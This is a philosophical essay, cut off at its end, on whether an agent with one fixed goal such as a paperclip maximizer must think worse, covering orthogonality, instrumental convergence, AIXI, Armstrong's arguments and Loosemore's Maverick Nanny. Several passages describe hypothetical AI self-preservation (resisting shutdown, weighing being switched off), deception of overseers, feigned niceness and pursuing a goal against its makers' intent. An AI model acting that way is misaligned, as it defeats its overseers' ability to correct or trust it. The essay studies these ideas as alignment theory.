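# Whether an Agent with a Single Fixed Goal Must Be Cognitively Impaired, and What Instrumental Convergence Implies

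## What counts as a cognitive defect in an agent with one goal

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical agent, usually an artificial intelligence (AI), that always chooses the action it expects to yield the most paperclips. It is the standard example of a single-goal agent, which wants one thing for its own sake and never changes that goal. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an article on a reference site about AI and mathematics, defines the quantity to be maximized as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent does not have to calculate this perfectly, as long as it prefers, between any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

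The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips on a mailing list. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon on a forum for AI researchers, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build a machine with that goal, and because they stir no feelings, whereas curing cancer or winning a war would. The entry also records the common reaction that a machine that turned the Earth into paperclip factories may seem "more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence".

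They reply that such conduct would be stupid in a human, who would be sacrificing life, love and variety, all of which humans want, but that the machine wants none of them. This answers the objection that the agent fails by its own standards, but another objection remains. An agent with so few wants might never become clever in the first place, or might be able to go on wanting paperclips only by withholding information from part of its own mind. That would be a fault in its thinking, and pointing out that its goal is alien to ours doesn't answer the objection.

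### Goals, utility and choice

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve a final goal. (Many authors write "terminal" for "final".) Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a person whose sister has pneumonia. The person wants to give her penicillin only because they expect it to cure her, and would fight to keep it from her if it seemed likely to kill her. Giving penicillin is the instrumental goal, and the sister's survival is the final one.

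The same essay turns the distinction into a small decision procedure. A utility function scores each outcome: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. Beliefs about the world enter separately, as the probability of each outcome given each action. With penicillin the sister lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is:

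EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it gives the penicillin.

Penicillin does not appear in the utility function, so its value comes entirely from the probabilities. If the agent believed that the chance of survival with the drug was only 0.1, the same procedure and utility function would lead it to withhold the drug. One could also replace the utility function with a count of paperclips without changing the rest of the procedure. The formula represents the agent's wants and beliefs separately, and the beliefs do not depend on the wants.

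Yudkowsky adds that this is an inefficient way to make decisions in the real world, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A real agent needs shortcuts, such as instrumental goals. An agent that has learned that B usually leads to C can aim at B first and work out the rest later. A good part of the disagreement about single-goal agents is over whether a mind built from shortcuts can keep its goals and beliefs as separate as the formula does, which is still an open question.

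An agent with one final goal may have any number of instrumental goals. Yudkowsky mentions people who think that an agent whose only final goal was to spread its genes would starve unless it also had a final goal of eating. He points out that these people don't spend all day opening car doors for fear that, without a final goal of opening them, they would be stuck outside their cars.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

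The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal, and describes the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

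Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the ends are reasonable. He borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man might still predict and plan impeccably. Similarly, a critic may call the paperclip maximizer irrational or monstrous without having found a flaw in how it predicts or plans.

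Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if a paperclip maximizer needed ten times the hardware of other agents to reach the same level of intelligence. Yudkowsky's distinction between a weak and a strong form, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, therefore matters. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues making paperclips, since that goal is tractable. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or subject to "weird defects of reflectivity", and that its only difficulty is working out which policies lead to many paperclips. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a slightly looser version, in which pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else.

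Under both the weak and strong forms, at least one suitable design exists. Yudkowsky concedes that some designs fit only some goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Neither form implies anything about which goals engineers will find easy to instil. The weak form allows a paperclip maximizer to be cognitively impaired, so whether a single goal impairs the mind that has it is a question about the strong form.

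Bostrom pairs orthogonality with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue similar instrumental goals. An agent that wants something in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it survives until then, keeps the same goal and has plenty of resources. Omohundro (2008) had already argued that unless its designers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources at other people's expense. If knowledge and foresight help achieve nearly any goal, a paperclip maximizer has reason to acquire both. This is the main argument that its narrow goal does not impair its cognition, but how far agents with different goals converge is disputed.

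### The paid-agent test

Yudkowsky offers a comparison for deciding whether a goal harms the agent that has it. He imagines aliens credibly offering a million dollars' worth of new wealth, or even a galaxy's worth of resources, for every paperclip. People who took up the offer would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. They would also remember to harvest and eat food, since that serves production.

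A cognitive defect is a shortfall in modelling, planning or self-reflection that makes an agent worse at achieving its own goal than an equally resourced agent paid to achieve it. Suppose two agents have the same computing power, data, tools and time. One wants only paperclips. The other wants quite different things, perhaps music, company and an understanding of physics, and makes paperclips because the pay is enormous. If the agent that wants paperclips must end up with fewer of them, its goal has put it at a disadvantage. The test is in effect whether the paid agent's love of music or physics would help it make paperclips that the other agent could not.

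The single-goal agent and the paid agent must start with equal resources, but stipulating that they are equally able in every respect would settle the question in advance. The claim that a single-goal agent must be impaired concerns the best agent those resources allow, so one badly built paperclip maximizer would not prove it. Some goals are also ones that no agent can do well at. Yudkowsky's examples are making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and making a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. Payment would not help with either, so failing at them reveals no defect. The agents are scored only on paperclips, so the single-goal agent loses nothing for its indifference to everything else and the paid agent gains nothing for its scruples.

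Yudkowsky also describes how his own thesis could fail the test. If any sufficiently clever mind would notice that paperclips are pointless and give them up, an agent could remain a paperclip maximizer only if something kept it from having that thought, and this blind spot might limit its intelligence elsewhere. The paid agent would not need the blind spot, because it could admit that paperclips are pointless and carry on for the money, like the person in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement who must sell titanium cubes to feed a family and keeps going even though cubes are boring. So Yudkowsky does not set aside questions such as "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing this goal?" If they proved especially hard for a paperclip maximizer, he would count that against orthogonality.

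The paid agent has to keep a further purpose in view beyond the paperclips, which might make it an unfair standard. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies that any competent agent already pursues many layers of subgoals without letting them interfere with each other, so one more target at the end of the chain should add little work. The article allows, for the sake of argument, that checking every step against a demanding final goal, such as human flourishing, might take 5% more computation. The agent with the richer goal would have to do that extra computation. If the paperclip maximizer were instead the one at a disadvantage of a few percent, that would strictly be a defect and would contradict the strong form read literally, but it would hardly support the suspicion that such a single-minded agent must be stupid.

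### Indifference, ignorance and narrow skill

Some of that suspicion comes from confusing three conditions: not caring about a fact, not knowing it, and being unable to use it. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer runs a steelworks whose workers will strike if it dismisses a popular foreman. It may not care at all about their anger and still keep the foreman, because it foresees that a strike would mean fewer paperclips. If it does not know how the workers feel, it dismisses him and loses a month's output. It might also know how they feel, and say so if asked, but dismiss him anyway because its planning never uses what it knows about people. Indifference alone is not a defect, but ignorance and the inability to use knowledge are defects wherever the paid agent would have avoided them.

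The same goes for moral facts, if there are any. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes a cube maximizer that could pass a written ethics exam and predict exactly which jokes people will find funny, but would choose its actions only by which option yields the most cubes. If such a machine did not truly understand ethics or humour, as a critic might argue, this would matter under the paid-agent test only if it led to a wrong prediction or a worse plan. A harder objection, which no definition can rule out, is that agents may in practice learn little about things they do not care about.

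People also mistake a narrow goal for a narrow skill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a narrow skill. It could search through chess positions but could not respond to problems outside the game, such as a power cut. *AI risk intro 1*, an introductory essay on a discussion forum, places it among the hand-written programs that gave computers their reputation for being logical, uncreative and brittle.

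Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. Its goal is as narrow as Deep Blue's task, but a machine that actually pursued that goal would need opponents, electricity and spare parts, and so would need to know something about people and markets. Deep Blue's helplessness away from the board is therefore poor evidence about single-goal agents. The robot is not evidence that such agents can be unimpaired either, because Omohundro assumes it is rational, and the example does not explain how something that only ever wanted to win at chess would become competent at so much else.

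### Three faculties and four views

A defect could lie in modelling, planning or self-reflection. Modelling is building and using a world model, which is whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of its actions. Planning is searching for actions whose predicted results serve the goal, including deciding when to stop and gather more information. Self-reflection is reasoning about one's own beliefs, goals and methods in order to find mistakes in them, predict one's later conduct and judge proposed changes to oneself. Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers modelling and planning. Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis adds self-reflection. An agent might model the outside world very well and still be unable to reason soundly about its own goal.

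There are four views on how the paid-agent test would turn out. The first is that the paperclip maximizer has no defect and would do as well as the paid agent, because anything that helps an agent think well also helps it make paperclips, so the maximizer has reason to acquire it. The second is that a single fixed goal damages intelligence, because learning and thinking well depend on having several wants, or wants that can change. The third, which falls between these, is that goals and beliefs share enough machinery in any workable mind that neither can vary completely independently of the other. The fourth is that intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals, so an agent that thought well enough would give up paperclips, and being unable to do so would show that its thinking was limited.

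## The case that a single goal causes no defect

The main argument that a single goal does not impair an agent's thinking is Yudkowsky's reply to an objection about curiosity. Critics object that a paperclip maximizer has no love of knowledge, so it will study paperclips and neglect electromagnetism, and a more curious rival will end up with better factories. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent knows. A capable agent would also see that studying electromagnetism leads to better factories, and would study it for that reason.

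### The critic's better policy

Policy A is to study only paperclips, and policy B is to spend some years on physics before building any factories.

1. The critic predicts that the agent will follow A, because physics does not interest it.
2. By the agent's own standard, this is a loss only if B would lead to more paperclips than A.
3. The critic must therefore believe that B would lead to more paperclips, and must have a reason, such as that factories need electric motors.
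4. An agent that can estimate the results of its policies at least as well as the critic has the same reason available to it.
5. The agent picks whichever policy it expects to yield the most paperclips, so it picks B.

If the critic is wrong and physics would not help, the agent loses nothing by skipping it. The same reasoning applies to taking care around machinery, keeping promises, or anything else a critic might expect the agent to neglect. Yudkowsky's examples are doing scientific research "for now" and pretending to be nice "for now", because the agent would stop either once it no longer led to paperclips.

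The argument depends mostly on step 4. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* names the property that would guarantee this step. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its strategy always does at least as well by the agent's own preferences as the best strategy that person can think of. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary player. When the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Likewise, someone who thinks of a plan that seems to beat an efficient paperclip maximizer's plan should suspect a hidden flaw in their own plan or a hidden strength in the agent's.

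The article concedes that nobody knows of an agent that is efficient in this sense outside very limited domains, and companies are no exception. A company's share price often rises when it corrects a mistake that investors had recognized for years, such as keeping the wrong chief executive. A company that cares only about profit nearly has a single goal, yet it can miss a better policy that many other people know about. In the comments, one participant doubts that arguments about advanced AI need so strong a property, and a reply grants that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". Yudkowsky's argument can rest on a weaker assumption. The agent only has to match the critic on the particular means that the critic names, and the usefulness of physics to manufacturers is widely known.

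A more careful critic would reject step 3, because curiosity may be useful where nobody can predict its benefits, and the critic then has no better policy to suggest. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there without any reason to think it important, and finds treasure. They answer that anyone persuaded by this example already thinks that investigating oddities is sometimes worthwhile. An agent could notice the same pattern in past discoveries. It could make a rule of investigating discoloured ground when that takes little effort, and strange squawks from the bathroom every time, and adjust the rule as results come in.

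The logic seems right to me, because the critic has only moved from a claim about one hole to a claim about a habit of digging, and a habit is also a policy that yields more or fewer paperclips. But this move does make step 4 harder to satisfy, since the agent now needs a good estimate of the value of information whose use it cannot foresee. People got their rough sense of this value from evolution, without having to work it out.

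### Curiosity, caution and sociability as means

If the argument works, instrumental reasoning does for the agent what feelings do for people. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people tend to confuse: enjoying discovery for its own sake, having an evolved drive to explore, and behaving in ways that uncover useful facts. A competent agent needs the behaviour, because it has to notice when something surprises it and keep attending to the surprise until it has an explanation. It does not follow that the agent needs the drive or the enjoyment.

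Caution works the same way. The essay cites AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that understood this could reject any plan in which a truck runs it over, without needing to fear death.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that the feelings are often a handicap. A chess player who grew fond of pawns would probably play worse than one who protected them only when that helped to win. Human curiosity leads people into useless puzzle games. For a long time it was satisfied with the explanation that Thor was throwing lightning bolts, while students today find the far more useful mathematics of lightning dull. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the feeling is one of many ways to get the work done. They don't predict that every AI will coldly calculate what is worth knowing, and they allow that language models may come to value some instrumental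 strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

Feelings have the advantage of speed. A person who smells smoke reacts before working out how being burned would affect their other plans. An agent that had to work out why it should survive each time it met danger would react too slowly, but it could store the conclusion as a reflex and revise the reflex if it stopped being useful. The reflex would then be an instrumental goal, and the agent would still have only one final goal.

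Sociability is harder to replace, because other agents may respond to what an agent wants as well as to what it does. Bostrom notes that an agent could miss out on beneficial deals if potential partners cannot trust it to keep its side. If they can inspect its goals, it may do best to adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify this. A paperclip maximizer in this position would get more paperclips by adding a second final goal. Having only one goal is therefore a disadvantage here, but not a cognitive defect, because the agent can understand both the deal and why nobody will offer it.

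### Predicting people without empathy

An agent that has to buy steel and hire workers must be able to predict people, but Yudkowsky argued in *Sympathetic Minds* (January 2009) that it doesn't need fellow feeling to do so. MinibearRex later summarized the essay in *Seq Rerun Sympathetic Minds*. Yudkowsky begins with mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. A person might work out from scratch how a car behaves, but a human brain is too complicated for anyone to do that in one lifetime. However, people have similar brains, so a person can predict someone else by putting their own brain into roughly the same state, seeing what they would do next, and expecting the other person to do the same.

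Yudkowsky calls this way of making predictions empathy. He distinguishes it from sympathy, which is smiling because someone else smiles and hurting because they hurt, and which changes what a person wants.

On his account, a paperclip maximizer needs neither. It could model a human being the same way it would model a blast furnace, though with a larger model, and keep that model separate from its decision-making. It would treat people well, and perhaps display a smile, when the model predicted that doing so would lead to more paperclips.

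This could still be an inefficient way to understand people. A paid agent with a humanlike brain would gain much of its understanding with little learning, while the maximizer would have to learn it from data. But the paid agent has that advantage because it resembles people. An intelligent octopus with forty different wants would also have to learn about us from data. And if simulating a humanlike brain were the most efficient way to predict humans, the maximizer could run such a simulation without adopting its wants.

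Writers disagree about whether a mind that learns would keep prediction and desire fully separate. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, describes an agent that learns to predict which states will bring it reward. If it represents its own pain and another's pain in similar ways, what it has learned about its own may carry over to the other's. It would then assign a negative value to the other's pain, even though it was trained on a purely selfish reward. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that this need not happen, just as a person can have different opinions about tofu and feta.

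If Millidge is right, some agents trained on a single selfish reward would acquire a second concern, and so would not be single-goal agents. But I don't think this shows that an agent without empathy must predict people badly.

### The size of the space of possible minds

Several other arguments support the claim that a capable paperclip maximizer is possible, though they vary widely in strength. One is that all human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds, so our sense of what a mind would naturally want comes from a very narrow sample. Bostrom observes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but that their brains would look almost identical on a table.

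Yudkowsky argues that if specifying a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible specifications, so a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false.

Having many chances to find something does not help if it cannot exist. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compares the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers. He adds that the argument would equally support the existence of powerful agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Advocates of orthogonality exclude such agents, and he suspects that sufficiently powerful thinking rules out other goals as well. He says the orthogonality thesis is true by definition, and useless, if "possible goals" just means the goals powerful agents can have.

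In his reply to Geraschenko, Yudkowsky grants that the size of mind space does not complete the argument, and that it would prove far too much if taken as a proof. He values the point as a corrective for people who ask what "AI" will want, as if AI were a single foreign tribe. He also points out that excluding circular preferences does not rule out the paperclip maximizer, since preferring more paperclips to fewer is not circular. That is fair, but the argument only removes a reason for thinking such an agent impossible and does not show how well the agent would think.

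### An agent built from factual questions

Yudkowsky draws on the philosopher David Hume for an argument that addresses the agent's thinking more directly. Hume noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that we can settle some plain questions of fact without first settling what is good. For example, we can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether it is better to be outdoors.

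The paperclip maximizer could be described as having its own ranking, "makes more paperclips", where people have "better". Yudkowsky thinks this invites an endless argument over which ranking is more justified, and prefers to describe an agent that consists entirely of factual questions. It asks how many paperclips a given policy would produce, which policy would produce a great many, and how many paperclips would exist if it ran a rewritten version of its own code. These questions have true or false answers, and none of them is about whether paperclips are worth making. The agent's conduct is therefore not evidence of whether they are, and it can go on making them without holding a mistaken moral theory.

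The distinction between questions of fact and questions of value also supports the claim that the agent need not be bad at modelling. The number of paperclips a factory will produce is the same whether the person asking wants paperclips or is only being paid for them, so wanting them does not make the question harder. The argument does not explain how a mind with limited time decides which of countless factual questions to ask, which is a form of what philosophers call the frame problem. Even if questions of fact are separate from questions of value, the mechanism that picks out the relevant facts may depend on what the agent wants.

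Some philosophers also reject Hume's view that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom gives three ways orthogonality could hold even if they are right. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivating belief, it might be highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, or its design might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires.

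These are enough to show that the combination is possible, which is Bostrom's aim. But an agent that stayed a paperclip maximizer only because it lacked certain true beliefs might make fewer paperclips because of that gap.

People can also accept a mild version of the thesis and think they have accepted all of it. In 2016 Yudkowsky sent the economist Bryan Caplan a short statement of orthogonality, which claimed, among other things, that AIs are not automatically nice and that means-end reasoning can find means "corresponding to a free choice of end". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the other statements too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that they were all roughly synonymous. They are not synonymous, because someone could agree that an AI might be cruel and still think that any highly intelligent mind must have many wants.

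### AIXI and other formulas with a blank for the goal

The most rigorous support comes from mathematical definitions of ideal agents that work for any goal. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI treats every computable environment and reward function as a hypothesis about the world. It first gives each hypothesis a weight that falls exponentially with its complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then acts to maximize expected total reward, given those weights and everything it has observed.

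Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence along the same lines:

intelligence of an agent = sum over all computable environments of (2^(−complexity of the environment) × the agent's expected total reward in it)

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the starting weights AIXI assigns to possible environments, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

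The definition does not specify what the reward is for. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong points out that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, such as a reward for each new paperclip. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems true in the extreme theoretical case.

Strictly speaking, AIXI would be pursuing the reward signal, and a faked signal would serve it just as well. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with any continuous utility function over the whole history of the agent's actions and perceptions, and proves that an optimal policy exists. "Continuous" here means roughly that events far enough in the future can change the score only slightly. This gives the designer a much wider choice of goals, though the agent still judges the world by what it perceives.

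A plain count of paperclips causes a problem because it has no upper limit. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that for agents of this kind, under assumptions he calls mostly plausible, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. The agent would then have no basis for preferring one policy to another. A score that rises towards an upper limit as paperclips accumulate would avoid this result. An agent with fifty goals would have the same problem if one of them were unbounded.

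The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is also shakier than Armstrong's paper suggests. Complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that some choices make AIXI misbehave drastically, because it never explores enough to overcome its initial bias. If one language sets AIXI's weights and another is used to score its intelligence, the score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This weakens AIXI as an example of perfect intelligence, but it does not suggest that AIXI would be worse at pursuing paperclips than at pursuing human happiness.

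The bigger limitation is that nobody could run AIXI, since neither the agent nor the measure is computable. Armstrong mentions computable variants, such as AIXItl, but they need enormous amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky describes later work on agents that can reason about themselves and can be given any utility function. As of early 2017, these took computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If a proposition of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, going from n = 5 to n = 6 raises the number of steps from about four billion to about eighteen billion billion.

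Yudkowsky argues that his opponents would then have to defend the odd claim that researchers can find an efficient version of such an algorithm if its goal is to protect sapient life, but not if its goal is to make paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect that difference.

The argument from an agent with unlimited computing power is a good reply to someone who thinks that all intelligent agents will turn out benevolent, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that an efficient mind needs several goals, whatever they are. Such an agent doesn't need shortcuts, so its definition cannot show whether the shortcuts that a real mind depends on would work as well with one goal as with many.

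### What Armstrong says a denier must accept

Armstrong tries to reason from impossible agents to possible ones. Like Bostrom, he first sets aside goals such as wanting to be less intelligent, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. He then imagines a super-agent like AIXI that has some goal G and must design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G. Its vast intelligence would let it design the most effective machine possible. The super-agent could never exist, but this doesn't matter, because the machine is possible if the design would work.

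To deny the orthogonality thesis, according to Armstrong, is to say that for some goal G all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being that had goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with huge resources and a million years to do it in.
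- A highly motivated human society with plenty of resources could not achieve G by its own efforts.
- No alien society could do so either.
- No form of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

He says the later claims all derive from the first and show how strong it is. To him, the claim about human society in particular seems to contradict everything we know about human nature.

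The list is hard to accept in full for paperclips, and anyone who says that a capable paperclip maximizer is impossible has a lot to explain. I doubt that the list is as strong an objection to the claim that a single goal makes an agent worse. A society that set out to make paperclips would consist of people who also wanted food, company and the respect of their colleagues, and a critic could say that it succeeded because of those other wants. A critic could also think that a paperclip maximizer would need twice the computing power of an agent paid to make paperclips, and still reject every item on the list.

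Armstrong's super-agent argument has a similar weakness, because the super-agent might find that a machine with several goals makes more paperclips than a machine that wants only paperclips. Natural selection favoured organisms that spread their genes, but the people it produced want food, sex, friendship and answers to questions, and seldom think about their genes. To rule out a similar result for the super-agent, Armstrong would have to assume the strong form of the thesis.

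He has a second list for people who accept that such agents could exist but doubt that we could build a superintelligent one. They must hold that someone with goal G who is able to build a superintelligence could not build one that shares G, and that no accident or error would produce one. They must hold that a superintelligence will always deceive its overseers, however careful they are, and will always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake. They must also deny that any trick could make a superintelligence serve G. One such trick is to promise a benevolent AI a large reward for a day's work on G, switch it off at the end of the day and start again with a fresh copy.

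The most telling example involves oracles, which are AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of ordinary human ability whose only goal is paperclips. The second AI asks the oracle what would follow from each of its options and picks the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they would act as a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so anyone who thinks such a maximizer is impossible must also think that nobody can build an oracle. The oracle does the modelling and has no interest in paperclips, so it is hard to see how the goal could impair the modelling. A critic's best answer is probably that the oracle would itself need something like curiosity to learn so much.

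Armstrong says that his results do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, though they make it more likely.

### How the agent comes to know better

Yudkowsky's argument about electromagnetism has the same gap as the oracle. It concerns an agent that can already tell physics is useful. An agent that knows almost nothing cannot reason its way to studying physics, because it doesn't know what physics would do for it. In the discussion under *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, one commenter accepts that a superintelligence could plan its way into curious behaviour but asks, "how do you get there?" The commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, since these add to the reward signal and let a system improve through free play.

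Another commenter on the same essay thinks that the need for curiosity depends on the learner's circumstances. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a grown cat's skills into its head, but a robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adapt to its new body within minutes. Robots that pooled their experience might need little curiosity, since each could commit to one theory of the world and the others could learn from its success or failure. They could also learn from the enormous record of what curious humans have already tried, so human curiosity would be part of the reason they needed none of their own. But a paid agent could draw on the same record, so it would give neither agent an advantage.

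Bostrom's thesis is only about which agents are possible, but he also thinks it would be easier to create an AI whose goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay than one with humanlike values. This is plausible if the hard part is specifying the goal, but would be less so if the hard part were getting a mind that cared only about counting sand to learn about the world.

Suppose that a curious agent needs one year to become a competent manufacturer and an agent that wants only paperclips needs ten. Both end up knowing the same physics, and from then on Yudkowsky's argument would be correct about both. If they had only twelve years in all, however, the slower learning caused by the second agent's goal would leave it with far fewer paperclips. A designer might prevent this by building in a rule to explore widely from the start, which the agent would follow without valuing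 exploration for its own sake. The argument doesn't rule this out, but it also doesn't show that a trained agent would keep treating the rule as a means to making paperclips.

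## The case that a single fixed goal damages intelligence

Slow learning would leave a paperclip maximizer behind its rivals for some years, but two critics describe flaws that, if real, more time would not fix. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that an agent which pursues a fixed goal even when everything else it knows counts against doing so has a central contradiction in its reasoning. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an agent with one goal and no other values could not tell which of the countless facts and options it faced were worth thinking about.

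### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore takes his main example from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximize human pleasure, that might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Loosemore calls this machine the Maverick Nanny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, had published a similar story about a superintelligence that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing.

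He insists that his complaint has nothing to do with human morals. The Nanny has one goal, and he thinks that the way it pursues that goal breaks ordinary standards of logical consistency. His version of the story runs roughly as follows:

1. The Nanny has a goal statement, which is to maximize human happiness.
2. Its planner concludes that the dopamine drip would satisfy the statement best.
3. The programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind, and that the plan comes from a mistake in the design.
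4. The Nanny knows that its reasoning can go wrong, and that the protests are evidence that it has.
5. It goes ahead with the drip.

A machine that takes the last step follows what Loosemore calls the doctrine of logical infallibility. It may be unsure of many things and attach probabilities to them. But once it has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its own reasoning may have led it to a foolish one, even when the evidence suggests so.

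Any machine as clever as its designers would know that its conclusions can be wrong. Its abstract concepts are imprecise, so it cannot be certain that what it identifies as happiness really is happiness. New information may overturn its current beliefs, and its probabilities contain errors. Engineers may still be revising its methods of reasoning, with unexpected effects on long chains of inference. It also has to stop its searches before they are complete, and its conclusion may depend on where it stops. The Nanny therefore acts as if it were infallible even though it knows it can be wrong.

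Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, adds the step that turns this into an argument about intelligence. If the Nanny ignored overwhelming evidence about the drip, nobody has any reason to think that it did so only once. It probably did the same thing all through its "childhood", in which case it could never have become superintelligent. He compares this to what students learn about logical systems, where a contradiction at the core spreads until it ruins the whole store of knowledge. (In classical logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can go on to prove any statement at all.)

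This would be a cognitive defect under the paid-agent test. An agent paid to make people happy could listen to the objection and look for the fault in its planning, while the Nanny would repeat the same kind of mistake wherever its planner went wrong.

### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about what to want

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of the longer essay, opens with the answer "No, it's not." The first commenter agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky believes in it. On this account, which another participant sums up by saying that the genie "knows, but doesn't care", the Nanny listens to and understands the protests, and learns that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers wanted.

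In terms of Yudkowsky's penicillin example, the protests change the probability the Nanny assigns to statements about its programmers, but not the score it gives to a world full of people on drips.

A paperclip maximizer's planner might recommend melting down finished paperclips to get steel for new ones, so that the stock shrinks every month. An agent that kept trusting the planner anyway would have the fault that Loosemore describes, and it would end up with fewer paperclips. The maximizer therefore has good reason to suspect the planner and look for the error.

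In the other, the agent's makers explain that they wanted only enough paperclips for the office and told it to maximize them by mistake. The agent believes them, but it has no contradiction to resolve, because "my makers did not want this" and "this will produce the most paperclips" can both be true. If the makers are likely to switch it off, the agent will take that into account because it affects production. It will otherwise carry on, as would an agent paid for each paperclip.

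The same distinction answers the point about the Nanny's childhood. A young agent would learn very little if it ignored evidence about how the world works, but it could understand its makers' intentions, be indifferent to them, and still learn chemistry, economics and everything else. Its makers might notice the indifference and scrap the agent. That would affect which agents survive development, but it wouldn't make the survivors any worse at thinking.

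An older exchange that Loosemore quotes involves the same confusion. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then filled the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. It could, but if both satisfy its goal, being able to tell them apart gives it no reason to prefer the face.

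### What Loosemore's argument does hit

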